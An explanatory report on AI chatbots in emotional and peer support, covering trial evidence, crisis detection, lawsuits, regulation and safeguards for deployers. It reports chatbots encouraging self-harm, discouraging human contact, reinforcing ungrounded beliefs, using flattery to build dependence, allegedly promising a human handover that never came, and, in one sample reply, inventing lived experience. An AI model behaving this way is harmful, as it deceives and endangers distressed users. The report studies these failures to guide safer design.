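Earlier experiments had left open whether a warmer AI does lasting good. Kirk and colleagues tested this by adjusting the internal workings of one model to make five versions, from cold and formal to friendly and full of jokes, expressions of feeling and claims of lived experience. Participants talked to their version about either emotional topics or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions had no effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% CI -0.05 to 0.05). The interval is narrow enough to rule out even a small benefit or harm.

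The friendlier versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Participants who had talked about emotional topics scored 7.5 points higher on that scale than those who had talked about politics. Talking about emotional topics also left people in very slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics did (0.06 standard deviations).

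Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person will come to miss the AI more while liking it less for every 11 people who discuss emotional matters with a friendly version instead of politics with a cold one. A service that judged its chatbot by how often people return would count that person as a success.

### How preferences shift

Shi and colleagues asked people how much they wanted AI companionship and how much they wanted human company, and found that the two were negatively correlated, though wanting AI companionship doesn't necessarily mean wanting less human company.

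In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people talked with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes, then said which they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues present this as a shift towards AI that occurs regardless of what people first preferred.

Among people who talked to the AI, the share choosing AI rose only 2.4 points, from 67.7% before the conversation. Among those who talked to a stranger, it fell 16.7 points, from 62.2% to 45.5%. This suggests that most of the gap comes from people who met a human and became more willing to talk to one again. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so we can't be sure how the answers would have changed without a conversation. But if a charity worries that its users are becoming attached to a chatbot, the result suggests that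 a brief conversation with a person might do a good deal to win them back.

In the longer part of the study, which used the same 981 people as the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants shifted towards AI. Before and after the four weeks, they said whether they would choose an AI to talk about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
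|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The team assigned the topics at random, so the topics caused the difference between the personal and impersonal groups. Personal conversations made people more open to AI and less open to humans. But after a month of daily practice with an AI, more than seven in ten in the personal group would choose a human.

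In the same trial, stated preferences had changed after four weeks, but topic had no significant effect on the time people reported spending with others. Behaviour may follow preferences later, or people may change their answers about AI and keep seeing the same friends. Shi and colleagues point out that they measured only what people said they would do.

Selection may also have enlarged the shift. The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the team left out those who had used the chatbot too little. That would have excluded anyone who tried it, disliked it and gave up.

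The table separates what chance decided in each study from what it did not.

| Study | What researchers assigned at random | Causal result | Association only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | No detectable overall effect on social health | More effect on relationships among people who saw Replika as human |
| Kirk and colleagues | How friendly the AI was, and the topic | More wish for AI companionship, no better emotional health | Comparison with people who used the AI only once |
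| *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* | Text or voice, and the topic | No significant effect on loneliness or time with people | Worse outcomes among heavier users |
| Shi and colleagues | Human or AI partner, and the topic | Preferences follow the partner and the topic | Preferences and the AI's particular behaviours, such as validation |
| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | None | More use, then more isolation |
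| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | None | More use with less time in person |

There is good evidence that chatbots change what people say they want, but only weak evidence that they reduce contact with people in daily life. The studies that suggest they do can't rule out that people who already have less contact are more likely to use chatbots.

### "Something beats nothing"

Supporters of AI support often defend it on grounds of access. Dunn gives a moderate version when she compares chatbots to potato chips. A starving person should eat them, she says, while "not letting them replace better forms of social nourishment". The argument has three premises:

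1. People who turn to a chatbot would otherwise have had no help.
2. The chatbot does them some good.
3. Using it does not cost them better help.

If all three hold, offering the chatbot leaves people better off, even if a human would have been better still.

The claim that people who use AI for emotional support would otherwise have had no help is false for many users. Most participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues were in professional care, and nearly all the English students who used chatbots had other help. But around two-thirds of those students still wanted more support, and a friend who helps on Sunday may not be available on Thursday night. The claim is more plausible if it means that users had no other help at the moment they turned to AI. It is also more plausible for people who keep quiet for fear of being a burden, since they might otherwise have told nobody.

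Trials that compared chatbots with a waiting list suggest that products backed by clinical staff can reduce symptoms for some weeks. The evidence for ordinary use is more mixed. A longer study by De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness, and that people underestimated how much it would help them. The trials by Guingrich and Graziano and by Kirk and colleagues found no lasting gain. Chatbots probably help in the moment but only a little afterwards, at least among people who were not in much distress to begin with.

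**Does it cost them better help?** Here a little algebra is useful. Let *a* be the average benefit of the AI, *h* the benefit that human help would have given, and *f* the share of users who give up that human help because they have the AI. Someone who gives up nothing gains *a*. Someone who gives up human help gains *a* and loses *h*. The average across all users is:

average gain = (1 − f) × a + f × (a − h) = a − f × h

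Here *a* is the same as C in the earlier comparison that separated the value of shared experience from the value of a human. The value of *h* is A if the lost help would have come from a peer who had been through the same thing, and B if it would have come from a kind neighbour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI support benefits a user by 2 points on some scale and human help by 5. If one user in ten gives up human help, the average gain is 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 points. If four in ten do, the gain is zero, and if six in ten do, users are on average a point worse off than they would be without the chatbot. The break-even share is the benefit of AI support divided by the benefit of human help, so the better the human help, the fewer users have to give it up before the average gain disappears.

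An average gain can hide losses for some users. If one in ten of 1,000 users is displaced from human support, 900 people gain 2 points each and 100 lose 3 points each. A charity that surveyed its users would find most of them satisfied. Even the 100 may be satisfied, because they can't compare the chatbot with the friendship they would have made on the forum.

The formula's result also depends on whether members leave the forum themselves or the charity closes it. If the charity keeps the forum open, *f* is the share of members who leave. If it closes the forum to pay for the chatbot, *f* is close to 1 for everyone who relied on the forum, and they lose about 3 points on average (2 − 5 = −3). The access argument can therefore justify adding a chatbot without justifying closing the forum.

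There is some evidence that AI support can benefit people and displace human support at the same time. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions that imitate emotional intelligence improved users' mental health but might damage their relationships offline. In the formula, *a* and *f* would then both be above zero, so neither finding alone settles the question.

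Of the three quantities, researchers have measured only *a* with any confidence, and mostly for supervised products over a few weeks. Trials of peer support workers give a rough value of *h*, a gain in personal recovery of about 0.2 standard deviations on top of usual care. But nobody knows what *h* is for the people who would leave a forum for a chatbot. They might be the people the forum helped least, in which case the loss would be smaller than the average suggests, or the most ashamed, who had the most to gain from meeting somebody with the same problem.

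Nobody has measured *f*. The shifts in preference don't measure it, because a person can prefer AI and still phone a friend, and the drop in Kai users' wish for therapy was only a change in intention. A carers' charity could measure it without much difficulty by giving a chatbot to a random half of its new members, leaving the forum open to all, and counting posts, replies and visits to local groups in both halves for a year. The difference in human contact between the halves would show how much the chatbot displaced, so the charity wouldn't need to ask members what they would have done without it.

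### AI that leads people to other people

The formula assumes that a chatbot can only reduce human help. If it also brings human help to a share *g* of users who would not have had it, the average gain becomes:

average gain = a + (g − f) × h

With the same invented numbers, if a chatbot displaced human help for 10% of users but brought it to 15%, its average benefit would be 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.25 points per user, compared with 2 points from the AI support alone.

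An experiment by Dunn and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that *g* is not zero. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the preparation mainly helped them work out how to begin. The woman whose mother is in care could likewise use a chatbot to practise asking her brother to take over the Sunday visits.

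Small differences in a chatbot's design may affect whether it replaces human support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots acted like a therapist, or encouraged them to keep talking, were more likely to use AI in place of human support. People whose chatbots suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted as people who received no such suggestion (odds ratio 2.00, 95% CI 1.34 to 3.49).

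Nearly all participants approved of suggesting professional or crisis support, but these suggestions had no detectable link with contacting anybody. How a chatbot should respond in an emergency is a separate matter. The findings are correlations based on people's memories, and people with close friends may be more likely both to get a suggestion to confide in someone and to follow it. Still, deployers have good reason to test whether asking "Is there someone you could tell about this?" works better than giving a telephone number. For someone afraid of being a burden, the suggestion would also have to address that fear, for instance by pointing to a forum where people have come to listen.

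### AI that helps human supporters

An organisation can also leave the conversation to people and use AI to help them. In *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support* (2023), Sharma, Lin and colleagues asked 300 peer supporters from TalkLife, an online peer support platform, to reply to posts from people in distress. Half of the supporters saw AI suggestions for making their replies more empathetic. Their replies scored 19.6% higher for empathy than the other half's, and the gain was 38.9% among supporters who said they found it difficult to give support.

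This experiment is among the clearest evidence that AI can improve what a peer writes. But the replies did not go to people waiting for help, so nobody knows whether they would have made those people feel better. Two later findings make that doubtful. In the loneliness trial with first-term students, the partners whose messages were less empathetic did more good. In the labelling experiments, people thought less of a reply when they only suspected that its writer had used AI. A supporter who accepts an AI suggestion may therefore improve the wording but lose some of the benefit of the reply coming from a person.

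It also isn't obvious what counts as a better reply. In a study in Singapore, Sim, Lee and Choo built a system in which an LLM played a distressed client, suggested replies to the supporter and displayed the client's emotions. Twelve peer supporters tried it, and five mental health professionals assessed it. Both groups thought it was promising for training, but the professionals repeatedly criticized the peer supporters' replies for missing signs of distress or giving advice too early.

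Some of that criticism is surely right, since missing a sign of danger is a mistake by anyone's standard. But peers learn not to steer a conversation the way clinicians do, so an assistant that follows clinicians' judgements will tend to make peers sound more like clinicians. This could happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it, and leave peers as little room to work in their own way as those who held clinicians' posts in the older trials. A service that wants to keep its peers distinctive would need experienced peers to write the standard, and perhaps to set different rules for danger and for ordinary conversation.

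AI may do more good in the parts of peer support that don't involve choosing words for someone in distress. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for staff at a peer-run organisation, which people with lived experience govern and staff. It helps a peer worker and a client turn a goal into steps, and finds services for housing, income or employment in a database that the organisation has checked. Fifteen peer workers and six clients tried it, and more than 90% supported its use.

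That shows only that a small group liked the tool, and many of them had a reason to want less paperwork. But the division of labour makes sense. If the assistant looks up services, a peer worker can spend the saved hour on something only a person can do, such as sitting beside a client in a benefits office. How the hour is used depends on the organisation, though, and a manager could as easily double each worker's caseload, leaving clients with less of their peer worker's time than before. A study could test this by giving the assistant to some peer workers and not others, then comparing the hours each group spends with clients.

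## Users in danger: who notices, who acts and who answers for it

Suppose that, a few weeks after the move, the woman whose mother is in care writes at two in the morning that her family would be better off without her. She may be exhausted, or she may be thinking of killing herself. Whoever reads the message has to notice the danger or ask about it, then get her help if she needs it. Somebody should be accountable if that goes wrong.

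### One message, three readers

A peer support worker employed by a service has had some preparation for this, often several weeks of training. In UPSIDES, workers took 12 core modules, and at the Ugandan site supervisors met them individually and in groups. But peer workers don't assess anyone, so in an emergency their main strength is that they can call a supervisor or an ambulance, and they usually know the person's name and address.

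They can also miss the signs, as the professionals in the Singapore study complained. A duty to report danger has a drawback too, because some people confide in a peer on the understanding that a peer can't have them admitted to hospital.

The man on the carers' forum has no training and no duty to reply. He is probably asleep, and he may not know the woman's real name or country. When he reads her message, he can write back, urge her to ring someone and alert a moderator, if the forum has one. Other members may assume somebody has already done so. But he may have felt the same way, and she may believe him when he writes that the feeling passed.

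A chatbot replies in seconds, and its developer has probably trained it to recognise when a user is in danger and give a helpline number. It can bring in a person only if the company or charity running it has set up a way to do so and pays staff to respond.

| | Peer support worker in a service | Stranger on a forum | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weeks, mostly in listening and sharing experience | None | The developer trains the model on examples of good replies |
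| Supervision | Regular meetings and someone to ring | A moderator, perhaps | Clinicians, a small review team or nobody |
| Power to call someone | Can ring a crisis team or an ambulance | Can urge the person to call | Can show a number, and can alert staff if the operator employs any |
| Responsibility afterwards | The worker answers to the employer, and the employer to the client | Almost none in practice | The operator and the developer, to an extent that courts are still deciding |

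### What is known of harm from human peers

The trials up to 2012 that compared peer workers with professionals reported no data on adverse outcomes, so they can't show how well peer workers handled danger. By contrast, the UPSIDES team recorded 52 serious events among 40 people: 44 hospital admissions, six deaths and two life-threatening emergencies. The team linked none of them to the support.

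Two of the 40 people had their serious event before the team assigned them to a group. Of the rest, 21 were among the 305 people offered peer support and 17 among the 310 on the waiting list. The risk ratio is 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.3, so peer support could have doubled the risk of a serious event or cut it by about a third. Finding no harmful event in 305 people is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. An admission isn't necessarily a harm, since it may mean a peer worker noticed something and acted.

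Nobody seems to have measured how forum members respond when someone writes about suicide. Informal online support is uneven, so a person in danger might get ten kind replies, one cruel reply or none.

### How chatbots respond in tests

Early results were poor. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) compared how 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots from May 2024, including GPT-4 and Replika, responded to two invented clients, one of whom had suicidal thoughts. The therapists asked the client to elaborate an average of 6.6 times, compared with 3.4 for the chatbots, which made more than twice as many suggestions. Scholich concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsafe for such conversations, especially in a crisis. Those models are long out of date, but the result suggests checking whether newer ones ask enough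 questions. The woman's message is ambiguous, and the only way to learn what she meant is to ask her.

LLMs also had trouble with ambiguity in later tests, which Varadarajan and colleagues summarise. They responded appropriately to questions about suicide when the risk was very high or very low, but often differed from experts at the levels in between. In some tests they were better than trained clinicians at judging whether someone else's reply to a suicidal person was appropriate. They were worse than clinicians at responding safely to delusions. Many of these tests use a single message, and none has been shown to predict what happens to real users at high risk.

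OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed published figures on a chatbot in wide use. Clinicians helped OpenAI write guides to good and bad replies. The company then used an automated grader to score two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult examples of each type of sensitive conversation.

| Subject of the conversations | Good replies, GPT-5 of August 2025 | Good replies, GPT-5 of October 2025 |
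|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The company chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that one reply in eleven goes wrong in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o counted 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer about other mental health emergencies. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a good clinician would defend some of the remaining "failures".

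The August column is worrying because that version was already in public use, and in difficult conversations about psychosis or mania it gave the desired reply about a quarter of the time. By October the problem had largely gone, so a charity that had built its service on the model would have had a much safer chatbot without changing anything itself. A later update could just as easily make it less safe.

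Someone who becomes suicidal may give hints over weeks, and a request that looks harmless on its own can alarm a reader who remembers those hints. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further improvement in suicide and self-harm cases. Safe replies improved by 50% within a single long conversation. When the signs were spread over separate conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

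The company gave no starting rates. If "improved by 50%" means 1.5 times as many safe replies, the model replied safely in at most two-thirds of those cases before the update, and the earlier figure of 95% must come from an easier test. ChatGPT now also keeps short notes on earlier signs of danger for a limited time and uses them in later conversations. In tests, these notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a mistaken note about someone's suicidal past could change how the chatbot responds to them afterwards.

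Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had used chatbots while in distress, and 54.0% said they had experienced at least one of three harmful behaviours: the chatbot encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them and 90.5% among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

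People with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits from chatbots as the survey's other participants, but more drawbacks. How often people used chatbots made no detectable difference, so heavier use doesn't explain this pattern. Perhaps people who are more unwell write things that chatbots handle badly. The survey relied on participants' memory and didn't separate old models from new ones, and only 3.0% of participants said their conversations were harmful often or very often.

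### One alert in eight

OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 150,000 and 70,000 people for every 100 million users. No human service could read every conversation to find these people, so software has to pick out the conversations a person should see.

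If a smaller chatbot has 100,000 weekly users and the same 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning, that is 150 people. A detector that catches 90% of them would find 135 and miss 15. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99,850 users, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one in eight alerts would be real. Most alerts would be false even though the detector is right about 99% of users, because so few users are in danger.

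The alerts arrive on average every nine minutes, day and night. If a trained person needs 15 minutes to read each conversation and decide what to do, reviewing them takes about 284 hours a week. Two reviewers on duty around the clock would be busy 84% of the time, and alerts would queue whenever several arrived at once. Keeping three on duty at all times would take about 15 staff working 35 hours a week, without allowing for holidays or sickness. Reading seven false alarms for each real one is dull, upsetting work, and a tired reviewer may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

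The operator could make the detector stricter, so that it flags fewer people. If it then caught 70% of the people in danger and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, alerts would fall to about 205 a week, about half of them real, and a much smaller team could cope. But the detector would miss 45 people in danger instead of 15. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many people in danger to miss so that the team can handle the remaining alerts, and it is better if they do so knowingly.

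A chatbot for people in distress would have a much larger share of users at risk. If that share were 5%, the first detector would raise about 5,450 alerts, and 83% would be real. But the reviewers would have nearly five times as much work, most of it with people who need a conversation, not just a quick check. A charity with 1,000 users and the original 0.15% at risk would get only 11 alerts a week, but it would still need someone on call around the clock.

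The same arithmetic affects the published estimates. Without correction, the first detector would put the share of users planning suicide at 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change such estimates, so 0.15% is best read as a rough guide.

### What happens after the alert

Some products, such as Kai, already have a handover. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more limited arrangement, available to adults since May 2026. A user can name one adult, who has to accept the role. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and offers ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message with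 no details of the chat.

Human review before the message goes out protects users from most false alarms. But an hour is a long time for somebody in immediate danger, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. The feature also covers only people who set it up beforehand and have someone they trust to name. Many participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had no such person.

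Telling a user that a human will take over when none will may be worse than offering no handover, because the user may wait for one. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who are suing OpenAI over his death, allege that ChatGPT showed him a message about a handover to a human and then continued the conversation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

Some people in danger don't want to be handed over to a human. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a statement about wanting to kill oneself. The favourite reply acknowledged the person first and then showed crisis resources. Participants were divided over an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The team also computed a score that is positive when someone prefers resources or a handover to continued, tailored conversation. It averaged 1.30 among people with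 no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with some and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk.

So the people who most need an alert are the least keen on it. Some may fear being admitted to hospital. Their preference doesn't settle what a service should do, since a suicidal person may later be glad that someone stepped in. But if people expect an alert, some of them will stop mentioning suicide, and a detector can't pick up what they don't write. Peer support workers with a duty to report face the same problem, but they can at least explain what will happen next and stay with the person while it does.

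### Lawsuits and inquiries

By December 2026, many courts were hearing cases about who is responsible for what a chatbot does. In February, a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there are now 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Most of the plaintiffs allege negligence, wrongful death and a defective product.

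KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias, who liked art and photography and died in April. The family alleges that ChatGPT steered him towards dark philosophical ideas and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he wrote about suicide.

In the case over Adam Raine's death at 16, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if the count is right, it is a weak measure of help, because in the survey such suggestions had no detectable link with whether people contacted anyone. A human supporter who had given that advice a hundred times without result would presumably have tried something else.

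Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in April that a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself can go ahead. Delusions are at issue in the case.

State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and on 14 October eight state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, filed separate suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also describe the chatbots' flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent.

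Kentucky is suing the company behind Character.AI over conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce this behaviour after the company added safety measures (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). That is some evidence that the measures work, but a reporter's few attempts would probably miss a rare failure.

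Much of the California litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, while people suing over a service generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional closeness before safety, are defects in a product. According to National Law Review, the court in an earlier case, *Garcia*, treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product. That ruling doesn't bind the judge in San Francisco.

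### Can a machine be accountable?

A common objection to chatbots in this role is that a machine can't be accountable for what it does. It can't lose its job, sincerely apologise or worry about what it missed. Varadarajan and colleagues list this lack of accountability among clinicians' reasons for caution, especially when users are suicidal.

The company that runs a chatbot can be held accountable for it. A court can make the company pay, and a regulator can make it change the product. Human support works partly in this way too. If a peer support worker misses a warning, the family will probably complain to the service that hired, trained and supervised the worker. The company is in some ways better placed to answer for mistakes, because a chatbot leaves a full record of what it wrote, unlike a talk in a hospital garden, and one correction to the model reaches every user at once.

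The reply is right in principle but depends on the company still existing to answer. Character.AI's maker is now in bankruptcy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general have stepped in to protect users in any sale. They are worried about the private conversations the company holds and about its voluntary limits on children's use, which a buyer could reverse. Several of their states had been investigating the company since a wrongful death suit in 2024.

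Responsibility can also be unclear when several organisations are involved. If a charity puts its name on a chatbot that a software firm built on a third company's model, each can blame the other two. The family of a user who came to harm would have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the firm's instructions to it or the charity's decision to have nobody on call at night.

The timing of accountability matters too. A peer worker who knows that she will have to explain herself tomorrow, and who cares about the woman, has a reason to stay on the phone tonight. A company's fear of lawsuits affects the chatbot's replies months earlier, when staff design them. Staff could respond by making the chatbot better at asking what someone means, or by having it show a helpline number at the first sad word and close the subject. The second approach protects the company in court but may leave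 the woman with nobody to talk to.

Accountability can't be a condition for every kind of support, though. Almost nobody could hold the man on the forum to account for a clumsy reply, and few people would close the forum for that reason. He is one person answering another and never offered a service. An organisation that invites thousands of distressed people to confide in its chatbot is offering one, so it is fair to ask who will read their messages at two in the morning.

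## Safeguards that deployers of support chatbots should adopt

A deployer is an organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, whether or not it built the model. The charity that runs the carers' forum would become one if it also offered a chatbot. Nine safeguards would reduce what people lose or risk by confiding in the chatbot. The law requires some of them in some places, mostly for children, and the charity would have to adopt the rest voluntarily.

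### The rules in December 2026

Several American states regulate support chatbots, and California, New York and Illinois each do so differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The charity's chatbot would probably count as one. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

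New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. It is narrower, covering only AI companions that retain earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that does not retain earlier conversations, even if many distressed people use it.

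New York and California have since passed stricter rules for under-18s. New York's governor signed a ban on "unsafe" chatbot features on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. Most of the duties in California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, start on 1 July 2027 (full text in GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

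These laws will affect adults too, because an operator that doesn't establish users' ages has to give all of them the children's protections. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets operators accept a user's word about age only if the user claims to be a minor. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one way of checking age must work without a government identity document. A charity that wants its users to stay anonymous may find it simpler to follow the children's rules for everyone.

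Adam's Law also repeals California's older duties towards users an operator knows are children, including a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, and the repeal has no later date of its own, so the old duties seem to lapse six months before the new ones begin. Deployers should keep giving the reminders during that gap.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act exempts peer support, but defines it as help from "individuals with lived experience", so a deployer can't use the exemption by calling its chatbot a peer. The act is less clear about whether comforting a carer who feels guilty counts as therapy. It defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat,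 or improve" someone's mental health, but it also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Britain's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, first considers whether a product's purpose is medical, much as the FDA does, so a chatbot that offers carers comfort and information would normally fall outside both regulators' medical-device rules.

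### Telling users that it is an AI

A charity that deploys a support chatbot should make clear that the chatbot is an AI, so that people can judge its replies accordingly. It should do this in the chatbot's name, at the start of every conversation, and whenever a user asks about the chatbot or the subject turns to personal experience.

The legal minimum is lower. At the start of a conversation, New York requires a notice that the chatbot is not human, at most once a day, and then another every three hours. Few people would see the later notices. Kai's users, for example, averaged 82 minutes a week on the app, so most would never have reached three hours in one sitting. California requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. One line on the first screen should satisfy the European rule.

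A one-line notice isn't enough for a relationship that lasts months, since some people in the labelling experiments missed a label that was on every page. The charity should therefore test what users know instead of checking whether the notice appeared. A month after people start, it could ask a sample of them "Who has been replying to you?" and offer the choices "a volunteer", "a nurse", "a computer program" and "I'm not sure".

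Reminders that a chatbot is not human may hurt lonely users. For example, a man with nobody else to talk to might have been writing about his divorce for an hour when a banner reminds him that he is not communicating with a human. He already knows that, and the banner may make him feel worse or stop him writing.

The evidence on reminding users that a chatbot is an AI is indirect but mostly reassuring. People rate a supportive message slightly lower when it is correctly labeled as an AI's, but participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment felt less lonely after talking to a companion they knew was an AI. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendliest chatbots did no more for emotional health than the coldest ones. If making a chatbot seem more human brings no lasting benefit, such reminders probably do the average user little harm.

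Reminders could still harm a few people without changing the average much. If they hurt 5% of users by half a standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.025 standard deviations, too little for any of these trials to detect. The charity could test for this by giving a random half of its users reminders during conversations as well as at the start, then comparing loneliness among the loneliest third of each half.

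For now, the easiest thing to improve about reminders that a chatbot is not human is their timing. A reminder is likely to feel like a rebuff right after a painful confession, but not at the start of the conversation. New York requires one every three hours, whatever the user has just said, but operators may add a kind sentence to it.

### No claims or hints of lived experience

Deployers can be tempted to give a chatbot invented lived experience, which gives people a false reason to trust it. Rutgers' *Keeping the “Human” in Human Services*, an interview with the peer support researcher Margaret Swarbrick, mentions a chatbot tested in Korea that posed as someone who had recovered from an eating disorder.

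Suppose the woman whose mother has just moved into care asks the charity's chatbot, "Have you ever felt like this?" This is a poor reply:

> Yes, I've been there too. When my mum moved into her home I cried for weeks, but it gets easier, and you'll see that you did the right thing.

This one is better:

> No. I'm an AI, so I've never had a mother to look after. Many carers on our forum describe feeling guilty after a move like this, some of them for months. I can show you what one of them wrote, or help you write to them. Or would you rather tell me about today first?

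In the poor reply, the chatbot invents a past and uses it to support a prediction and a verdict that it has no grounds for. The better reply answers her question in its first word. She can check the statement about other carers on the forum, and she has a way to reach them. She can also ignore the offer and keep writing.

Testers should score a chatbot's replies for warmth and usefulness, as well as check whether it claims experiences it hasn't had. The reply "As an AI, I don't have feelings. Please contact a professional" is honest and would pass that check, but it doesn't help someone seeking support at two in the morning.

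The charity should write a set of test messages and run them before launch and after every model change. Some should ask directly about the chatbot's past. Others should ask it to talk like someone who has been through the same thing, press it after it has said no, or end a role-play with a serious question. The charity should also test these messages late in long conversations. Graders should look for explicit claims of lived experience and for hints of it, such as "many caregivers have shared with me," which Goel and colleagues found.

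Passing a small test is weak evidence that a chatbot rarely invents personal experience. If testers find no cases in 300 replies, the true rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies). For a chatbot with 100,000 weekly users who each receive 20 replies, that would be 20,000 of the two million replies it sends each week. Lowering the limit to 0.01%, or 200 replies a week, would take 30,000 test replies with no cases. The rate in real use should be lower than in testing, since the test messages are meant to provoke failures, but deployers also need to check samples of live conversations.

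Goel and colleagues suggest using software to review and correct replies before users see them. This would catch some failures, but it could also delete "I've been there" from a real carer's story that was appropriate to share.

None of these laws specifically forbids a chatbot from inventing a past when it talks to adults. An operator in New York could show every required notice and still let its chatbot tell an adult about looking after its mother, although general consumer protection law might apply. For children, New York will ban replies suggesting that a chatbot is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions", and California will ban claims to be human or capable of emotion. New York's ban also covers fictional characters, so a 17-year-old couldn't rehearse a hard conversation with a chatbot playing his brother, even though he would know it was pretending.

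There is little evidence that people are harmed when a chatbot invents personal experience, and the main argument against doing so is that the claims are false. But leaving them out probably has little downside.

### Real people's accounts, with consent and a named origin

A support chatbot has no lived experience, but it can share stories written by people who do. A charity deploying one would need a register that records who wrote each story, when, what they agreed to, and how to withdraw it. The chatbot should show the words unchanged, with a label such as "Tom, who cared for his mother, wrote this for us in 2026". Contributors can use another name in public as long as the charity knows who they are.

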